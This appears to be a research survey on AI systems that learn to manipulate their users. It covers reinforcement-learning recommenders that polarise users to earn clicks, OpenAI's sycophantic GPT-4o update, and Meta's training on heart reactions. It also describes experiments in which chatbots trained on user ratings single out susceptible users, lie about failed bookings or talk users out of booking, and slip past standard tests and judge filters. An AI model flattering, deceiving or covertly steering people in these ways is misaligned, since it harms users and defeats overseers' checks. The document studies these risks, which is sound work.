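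Designers want a recommender system to find out what people like and show it to them, but the system can also get more clicks by changing what people like. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, either because the platform has more material for them or because people with strong tastes click more than people with mild ones. Training reinforces whatever recommendations led to more clicks later on, whether those clicks came from a better guess about the user's tastes or from a change that made those tastes easier to predict.

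### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) explains how this incentive arises, using two hypothetical students who have each clicked the same three articles about politics at their university. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but the first student is more likely to click an article about national politics. Her interests therefore affect the system's reward even though the system has no record of them. What she reads may change her interests, so a recommendation can raise the system's reward by changing her interests and therefore her later clicks.

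Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if a system can increase its expected reward by changing people's interests. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's interests. The second definition is hard to check outside a simulation, because nobody can train a system in that world.

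User tampering differs from an agent's tampering with its own reward function because a click earns the same reward before and after the system changes the user, and only her probability of clicking changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore argue that several repairs proposed by Armstrong, Everitt and their colleagues don't apply to user tampering. Those repairs require that the user's true preferences don't affect what the agent observes next, but a recommender has to observe how users react to learn anything. One repair that might still work is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original interests predicts, instead of her actual clicks. But like the initial reward objective, this would ignore any interest in politics that she later developed on her own.

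In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system recommends 30 political articles in a row to one of five users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking either of the others. Each article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this backlash on studies of real social media users, but greatly simplified it.

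The system used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, and learned a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the series, it showed centrist and left-wing articles to left-wing users to identify their preferences. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but did not use the strategy on the centrist, because opposing articles had no effect on him. It also used the three-stage strategy on users who had not appeared in training.

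This can increase the expected number of clicks. The strong left user would click on an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 out of 30 left-wing articles. If n right-wing articles are enough to raise her click probability to the 75 percent limit, the system can expect 0.1n + 0.75(30 − n) clicks, which is more than 12 as long as n is 16 or less.

A much cruder rule earned about as much reward. It recommended articles at random for the first ten and then always chose the source with the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy even though a similar reward was available without it. However, the crude rule shows about three opposing articles by chance in its random phase, so some of its reward may also come from polarisation. The researchers also built the backlash into their simulation, so their result is good evidence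 that an ordinary learning algorithm will exploit such an effect, but it can't show how strong the effect is in real people.

### Incentives that training hides

A system may have an incentive to change its users but never learn to act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent. For example, a news recommender that learns only from the next click may never learn that it could make its readers more predictable next month. Its developers may assume it is safe, and later change the training method in a way that reveals the incentive.

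The researchers tested this with a simple game. At each step an agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 1/2 but raises its next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2. The agent is set to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates anyway, it is giving up present reward for future reward, as a recommender must when it shows people articles they dislike to change what they want.

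Agents with ordinary training almost always defected, as intended. Population-based training instead trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Under this method, agents in large populations often cooperated, although each still learned only from its current reward. Agents that had cooperated on the previous step tended to score better when agents were compared, so cooperation spread. Even without a population, Q-learning agents failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. A Q-learning agent usually repeats its last action, so it tends to be cooperating when the benefit of its previous cooperation arrives, and it wrongly credits that benefit to its current action.

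Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. They assumed that seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and that readers who dislike the top article visit less often. A recommender can then become more accurate by changing its readers' interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more of these changes above 60 percent accuracy and fewer below it. A company that tested only a weak early version of its recommender could therefore miss the problem.

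The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of any change a learner causes goes to another learner. This largely worked in the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Predicting preference shifts before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that before companies deploy a new recommender, they estimate how it would change users' preferences. Checking these estimates requires knowing users' true preferences, so the researchers used simulated users.

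Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item she might choose. An item's engagement value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preference, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. At each step the user sees a selection of items and picks one, usually one that suits her. She expects future selections to resemble the most common items in the current one, and her preferences then drift towards ones that those selections would satisfy.

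The users' preferences start near 130 degrees. By design, users choose more consistently around 80 degrees, and most consistently around 270, which gives a recommender an incentive to move them there. A user at 270 degrees is 140 degrees from where she started, so an item that perfectly matches her new preferences would score about −0.77 by her original ones.

A real company can't observe preferences, only what it showed people and what they chose. The method therefore uses logs of past interactions to train a neural network to predict how preferences change. The logs here contained 10,000 sequences of ten steps, and the researchers held back a quarter of them for testing. The network uses a user's history to estimate how probable each preference is at the next step. An assumed rule for how people choose, a version of Boltzmann rationality, turns this estimate into a prediction of the user's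 next choice. Training adjusts the network to make the user's actual choice more probable under this prediction.

To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the company lets it interact with the network. The recommender offers a selection, the network simulates a choice, and both become part of the history for the next step. Averaging many such runs shows how users' preferences are likely to change. In the simulation, the network estimated preferences about as well as a method that knew the true rules for how they changed, even when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong. It also predicted how preferences would drift under purely random recommendations, although the logs came from other recommenders.

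The company must then decide whether the predicted shift is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues pick two baselines that they consider reasonably safe and treat large departures from them as a warning, without trying to define good and bad shifts. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender, much as the inaction policy does in their later work.

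They measure the departure by taking the items the user chose and subtracting their value under the baseline preferences from their value under her current ones. It is large if she now enjoys a feed that she would once have hated. The penalised recommender maximises engagement minus a penalty for each departure. Let r be the value of her choices by her current preferences, r_0 their value by her initial preferences, and r_n their value by the preferences she would have had under random recommendations. With a weight of one third on each penalty, the objective is

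r − (r − r_0)/3 − (r − r_n)/3 = (r + r_0 + r_n)/3.

The three sets of preferences then count equally, as in the researchers' own weighting. The table below gives each value's total over a series of recommendations. The first four systems learned by interacting with the simulated users, and the last two by interacting with the network's imitation of them.

| Recommender | Current preferences (r) | Initial preferences (r_0) | Preferences under random recommendations (r_n) | Sum |
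|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty, trained on the network | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long-horizon, penalty, trained on the network | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

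Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, and it drove users into one small region of the circle. Their choices were worth almost nothing by their initial preferences. The one-step system pushed users the same way, but less far. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines, though engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this drop as slight, but it is 30 percent, which a company that sells advertising might not accept. The penalised systems' high sums are also less impressive than they look, because those systems were trained to maximise the sum.

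The last two rows matter most in practice, since training an unpenalised recommender on real people could cause the harm the company wants to prevent. The penalty worked almost as well when the system trained on the network. But a real company would also have to use the network to evaluate the result, and it was less reliable for that purpose. For the unpenalised system trained this way, it estimated a sum of 7.17, more than twice the true value of 3.36. For the penalised system, it estimated 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The network ranked the two correctly but made the unpenalised system look much safer than it was, possibly because that system moves users to preferences that seldom appear in the logs.

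The researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they acknowledge that real people's preferences change in more complex ways. Their random baseline is also questionable, because a random feed influences people too. In the simulation, it moved most users towards 80 degrees. Both baselines also count welcome influence against the system, as constrained real-time reward does.

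### How far ahead a recommender should plan

Some researchers recommend keeping a system's horizon short so that it can't benefit from changing its users, while others point out that even a system with a one-step horizon may have an incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing somebody's mind about a subject takes twenty recommendations, a system that plans only ten steps ahead can't learn to do it during training.

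A longer horizon also makes influence more worthwhile, because influence often reduces reward at first. Suppose that the strong left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation needs ten right-wing articles to reach the 75 percent limit. Each of these earns the system 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing article would, for a total loss of 3. Each later left-wing article then earns 0.35 more than it would have without the influence. The plan therefore increases total expected clicks only if the horizon is at least 19 articles.

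Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a deterministic setting in which a person has two possible reward functions and some action by the system switches her permanently from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average real-time reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, then every policy that maximises real-time reward will make the switch, provided the horizon is long enough. Switching her loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain grows with each further step. Even a very strong objection from her original self only adds to the fixed loss, so it can lengthen the horizon needed to make influence optimal but cannot prevent influence from becoming optimal.

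The third effect favours longer horizons, because they can reveal the delayed harms of influence. The paper's example is clickbait, a headline that promises more than the article delivers. Suppose a trusting reader gives a reward of 2 for an honest headline and 3 for clickbait, but after one piece of clickbait she loses trust, and every later headline yields only 1. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait yields 3 + 9 × 1 = 12, while ten honest headlines yield 20. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

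Even the ten-step system would get its highest total, 21, by showing nine honest headlines and then one piece of clickbait, because nothing after the last step counts. A longer horizon discourages only those harms that eventually reduce the reward. A reader who feels cheated clicks less, but a contented partisan may click more, in which case planning further ahead strengthens the incentive to polarise readers.

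### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments have tested whether changing a feed changes its users' attitudes, with mixed results. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two experiments on Meta's platforms from 2023. Showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources did not reduce polarised attitudes, and neither did showing them fewer reshared posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that another of the Meta experiments, which replaced the usual feed with a chronological one, had no effect on polarisation either.

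An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests one reason why turning an algorithm off may have little effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and it increased engagement. Switching the other way had little effect on people's views.

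Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. Its users began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the researchers switched the algorithm off. The study had 4,965 participants, according to a summary by Nature Asia, which notes that earlier studies could not determine whether users' first exposure to an algorithm had already shaped their views.

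A company's users have usually spent years with its earlier recommenders, so their current preferences are a poor guide to what they wanted at the start. To account for this, the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues proposes estimating users' initial preferences from their later choices, then simulating how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The choice of baseline matters because, in the X experiment, switching to a chronological feed didn't restore the views people held before they used the algorithm.

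The X experiment had no detectable effect on which party people identify with. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) also changed feeds without the platform's help, using a browser extension to rerank people's feeds on X for ten days. Stray and colleagues report that moving polarising posts down reduced affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party, by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) notes that moving such posts up increased it. That paper also reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation.

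These studies show that a feed can change some political attitudes, but they don't show that a recommender has learned to make its users easier to please. Engagement rose on X, but it would also have risen if the algorithm had only become better at finding posts that people already liked. The shift to the right may simply reflect which posts the algorithm promoted. To test for user tampering, researchers could compare recommenders with short and long horizons, then show all participants the same random posts. If people who had used the long-horizon system clicked more, or more predictably, this would suggest that the system had changed them in ways that improved its performance. Such a study would ideally last years and cover tastes in music or news as well as politics.

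### Ranking by something other than engagement

Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to test five alternative ranking algorithms on the desktop feeds of 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Two of the algorithms moved up posts that automatic classifiers rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. A fourth recommended posts that contradict stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

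On average, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. Only two algorithms had a statistically significant effect on polarisation individually: the one that also moved down insults and outrage, and the one that added news.

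People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. However, people reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side. They expect a larger effect on polarisation if platforms adopted such rankings themselves, because the extension did not work in mobile apps and gave people no reason to change what they post.

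Unlike rankings based on clicks, these rankings use a classifier that gives a post the same score whoever reads it, so a system can't raise that score by changing its readers. But the score therefore contains no information about whether a particular reader wanted the post or benefited from it. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest, but haven't tested, a compromise in which one part of a recommender serves the user without planning ahead, while other parts use reinforcement learning on behalf of content creators or society.

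The new rankings are also designed to change people's attitudes. A safe-shift penalty would discourage this influence as well as harmful influence, because it measures only how much people have changed. To justify the rankings, their designers have to argue that less hostility between parties is better, even for users who never asked to feel less hostile.

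## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

A ChatGPT user can click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down under an answer. These ratings cost the developer nothing, and they come from the people who asked the questions, whereas paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions. A user who asks about her business plan may give a thumbs-up because the answer praised the plan, although a developer who trains on the ratings hopes it means the answer helped. She usually rates the answer long before she finds out whether the plan works.

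If users rate praise highly, a chatbot trained on their ratings can learn sycophancy, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them when an independent judgement would serve them better. The best-known case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within a week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to its model GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed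 with sycophancy* on May 2.

In the second post, OpenAI describes how it trains such updates. During reinforcement learning, it scores each answer by weighting several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

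Changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose the old reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.08 in favour of the flattering answer. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.12. With all three, it trails by 0.04, and training then makes the flattering answer more likely.

OpenAI had checked the complete update before releasing it. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results with the old version's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed that risk for a while,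 but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update. It measured usage, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and which answers users preferred, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. The results could therefore improve whether the answers had become more useful or only more pleasing.

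### What OpenAI established and what it supposed

The dates, the added reward, the test results and the decision to launch are documented, but OpenAI is less certain about what caused the sycophancy. Its early assessment is that several changes combined to produce it. OpenAI believes these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that this happens broadly. Neither post includes results from training the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change that signal caused.

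The posts also leave it unclear how new the practice was. According to the first, OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, while the second describes the update as introducing an additional reward based on that data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took this to be the company's first such reward. In a comment reproduced in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

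In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It gave no data on how those interactions evolve. People may tire of compliments that pleased them in the first week, or they may come to rely on praise and want more of it. They may also approve of bad advice and regret it a month later, even though their preferences have stayed the same.

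OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight in future. This would help if users grow bored with compliments or regret following bad advice. But if they come to rely on praise, training on long-term satisfaction will reward praise too. In the example by Carroll and colleagues, Alice's assistant soothed her worries about her diet because it was maximising her future satisfaction.

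OpenAI also promised to change its release process. It will test for sycophancy, give hands-on testers more influence, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch even if the A/B test looks good. The company also plans to let users choose among several default personalities, since one default can't suit 500 million people. That would help users who want a blunter assistant, but those most at risk from flattery might choose a personality that flatters them.

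### Training on heart emojis

Meta published the measurements that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues describe training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. This correlation doesn't show that getting the same people to give more hearts would make them stay.

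The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had received one. They checked it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained directly for hearts. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had observed in how often users gave hearts. They then trained new versions on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and tested each version with real users on at least a million prompts.

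| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to close a conversation on a good note, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model trained hardest for hearts therefore started saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes again and again to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became more cheerful.

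The reward model had correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but the assumption that more hearts meant better conversations was wrong, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

Hearts also conflicted with safety. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness and safety largely held up, which describes the model trained with the lighter weight on hearts better than the one trained with the heavier weight.

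Only about 0.1 percent of answers received a heart to begin with, so the 28 percent increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The change in tone affected everyone who used that version, including the great majority who never give hearts.

A drop in engagement can reveal some failures of this kind. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chatbot trained to be engaging. On users' prompts, the reward model scored the twelfth version's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. But engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent in a live test. The developers concluded that the chatbot had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. OpenAI's live test in April 2025 gave no such warning, because the users in it liked the sycophantic version.

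### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test how far training on ratings might change a chatbot's behavior, because companies can't ethically test this on vulnerable people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training, and repeatedly trained it on ratings of its own answers.

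In each round, the current model talks to users simulated by another language model, which also rates the answers from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of comparisons, then trains the model to give more answers like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. The next round starts with the updated model.

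The researchers used four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling or flight booking, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | Sub-environments | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | 12 | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Help with bookings | 4 | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, change the subject or discourage the booking |
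| Advice about a risky action | 8 | Advice that led them to take the risk, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | 4 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except for some of its advice on risky actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. When all users gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers found the same pattern in three versions of another model, Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

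They were surprised that it happened so quickly, because the method tries new behaviour only through random variation in the model's answers, and safety training had made harmful answers rare. A plausible explanation is that training reached the harmful answers in small steps. An answer slightly more indulgent than usual gets a slightly better rating, so training makes that level of indulgence normal. Random variation then produces answers that are more indulgent still.

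Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming. They distinguish it from feedback tampering because the model exploits how users already give ratings and doesn't need to change their preferences. A user's wish to quit gambling can stay the same throughout the conversation, and she can still give a higher rating to the answer that tells her to keep gambling.

### Singling out the susceptible

Most people in therapy-style conversations would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a habit they want to break, so the researchers mixed susceptible users with others who rewarded sound advice. Each user came with a short profile, like one from a chatbot's memory, and the profiles of susceptible users suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone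 else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why being rare didn't protect susceptible users. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 3. A model that encouraged everybody would lower its average rating by 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 3 = 2.88 points. A model that encouraged only the susceptible users would raise its average by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points. That gain is small, but no user's rating falls, so training favours this behaviour as long as the model can tell the two groups apart.

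The model needed surprisingly little information to target susceptible users. In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, the researchers replaced the hints about gullibility with a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the hints, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another test, users in both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to identify the susceptible ones from the rest of the conversation. It acted harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and in 20 percent of those with the others.

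Annotators are harder to target individually than users, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer and can only exploit weaknesses that many annotators share. The information about individuals that makes personalised reward models useful also makes it possible to target them.

### Why the standard tests missed it

The researchers gave the trained models two tests for sycophancy and one for toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions, sometimes with a note that the user believes a wrong answer. In the other, it comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, sometimes with a note that the user wrote it or likes it. In the toxicity test, the model completes sentences and a program checks them for abusive language. Even models trained entirely on exploitable ratings often scored no worse than before training. Models trained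 with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as before.

None of these prompts resembles a conversation with a dependent user about her habit, and a model can encourage the habit politely. The tests didn't include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. That behaviour also appeared in sub-environments that weren't in training, and sometimes in other settings. For example, a model trained to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings.

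Testing the model on therapy-style conversations would not be enough either. In a representative sample of 200, about four would involve a susceptible user, so the average score would hardly change even if the model harmed all four. A developer can look for such cases in its own training conversations, but outside evaluators usually can't see those conversations.

### Safety training and filtering

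One precaution is to continue safety training alongside the training on ratings. Williams and colleagues tried this, drawing up to 75 percent of the training examples from public datasets of judgements about harmful answers. This improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, so a developer who relied on those scores would wrongly conclude that the precaution had worked.

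Another approach is to use a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples and left only borderline ones, but training on those was still enough to teach the model to produce clearly harmful answers.

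In the booking setting, the judge could see that the booking had failed, and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception. The filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a lie that users would eventually discover. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The judge often missed this manipulation, and users might never notice it. Users who no longer wanted a ticket also had less reason to complain about not getting one.

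Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason in writing before answering, the reasoning nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user. They needed an elaborate prompt to get detailed reasoning, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### How far simulated ratings represent real ones

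Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users would like. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk always enjoyed it. The researchers acknowledge that these conditions are unrealistic and claim only that manipulation can arise in plausible settings, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often manipulation happens in products.

Some of the assumed weaknesses are nevertheless common. People like to have their opinions confirmed, and they rate advice before seeing its consequences. The booking case doesn't require a gullible user, because travellers can't see an error message shown only to the chatbot.

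Every simulated conversation received a score, whereas real users in Meta's data gave a heart to only about one answer in a thousand. A large company can still collect many hearts. Han and colleagues had 100,000 answers with hearts, so if 2 percent came from susceptible users, the reward model would have been trained on 2,000 examples of what such users like, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation.

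Companies also combine ratings with other rewards. Williams and colleagues trained on ratings alone in their main experiments, while Meta gave hearts a weight of at most 0.3, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The worst behaviour Han and colleagues describe, needless goodbyes, is far milder than encouraging an addiction. But they compared average results and results by type of conversation, and neither comparison would reveal worse treatment of a small group of users. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where emotional dependence seems most likely.

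The simulated conversations were also short, with only one or two chatbot answers in each. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but this training was unstable and did not significantly increase harm. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that somebody talks to every evening for a year, which is the kind of use that OpenAI's remark about evolving interactions suggests.

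### What agreeable answers do to people's judgement

Users may rate flattery highly even when it can do harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people considered a conflict with another person. Those who read sycophantic answers to a hypothetical conflict were 28 percent less willing to take steps to repair it than those who read non-sycophantic answers. In live chats, the difference was 10 percent. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

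A developer who replaced thumbs-up ratings with trust or return visits would therefore still have rewarded the sycophantic model. The study measured people's intentions, not their actions, and some people are right not to apologise. But it also suggests that sycophantic answers may influence users by making them less likely to consider the other person's point of view, which should worry anyone who wants good advice.

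Longer use may change what people want from one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studied people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot, and found that sycophantic conversations changed how they approached their close relationships. Most participants chose the sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones because it was easy to talk to and they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better. If friends come to seem tiring by comparison, this is induced change, and it would also lead people to use the chatbot more. Developers who measure long-term satisfaction could then mistake this harm for success.

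Other results are less alarming. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed subjects such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and they changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to. In another, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

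Participants in the discussions rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But in a separate test where a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic one. All four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, so the instructions affected how readily the model gave in, not its general knowledge.

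Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The study doesn't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer, because it measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The accuracy-first version may also have been colder in tone. If so, disagreeing more warmly might close much of the gap in approval.

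The two sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. Ratings may therefore push a blunt model towards agreement but do little to make an already agreeable one more so. This is somewhat reassuring for average users, but in Williams and colleagues' experiment a small susceptible group was enough to reward more extreme behaviour.

### Sycophancy in current models and where it starts

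The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini was already quite sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views on research questions about language technology 71.7 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be neutral. When users said they really liked a piece of work, it gave more positive feedback in 94.7 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 65.2 percent for the accuracy-first version. Naveed and Fain note that a single score can hide differences between models. The mildly and strongly sycophantic versions both validated users in 94.3 percent of answers, but the strongly sycophantic one took both sides of the same moral conflict in 62.7 percent of cases, compared with 40.7 percent for the milder one.

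Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and then train it on preferences. On each of three tests, each model's sycophancy score after fine-tuning was at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

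Fine-tuning made all three models more likely to agree with users' opinions and protect their self-image, but less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, from 81.8 to 93.5 percent, came after preference training, during a stage that rewards answers whose correctness a program can check. Blaming human raters for all sycophancy is therefore too simple.

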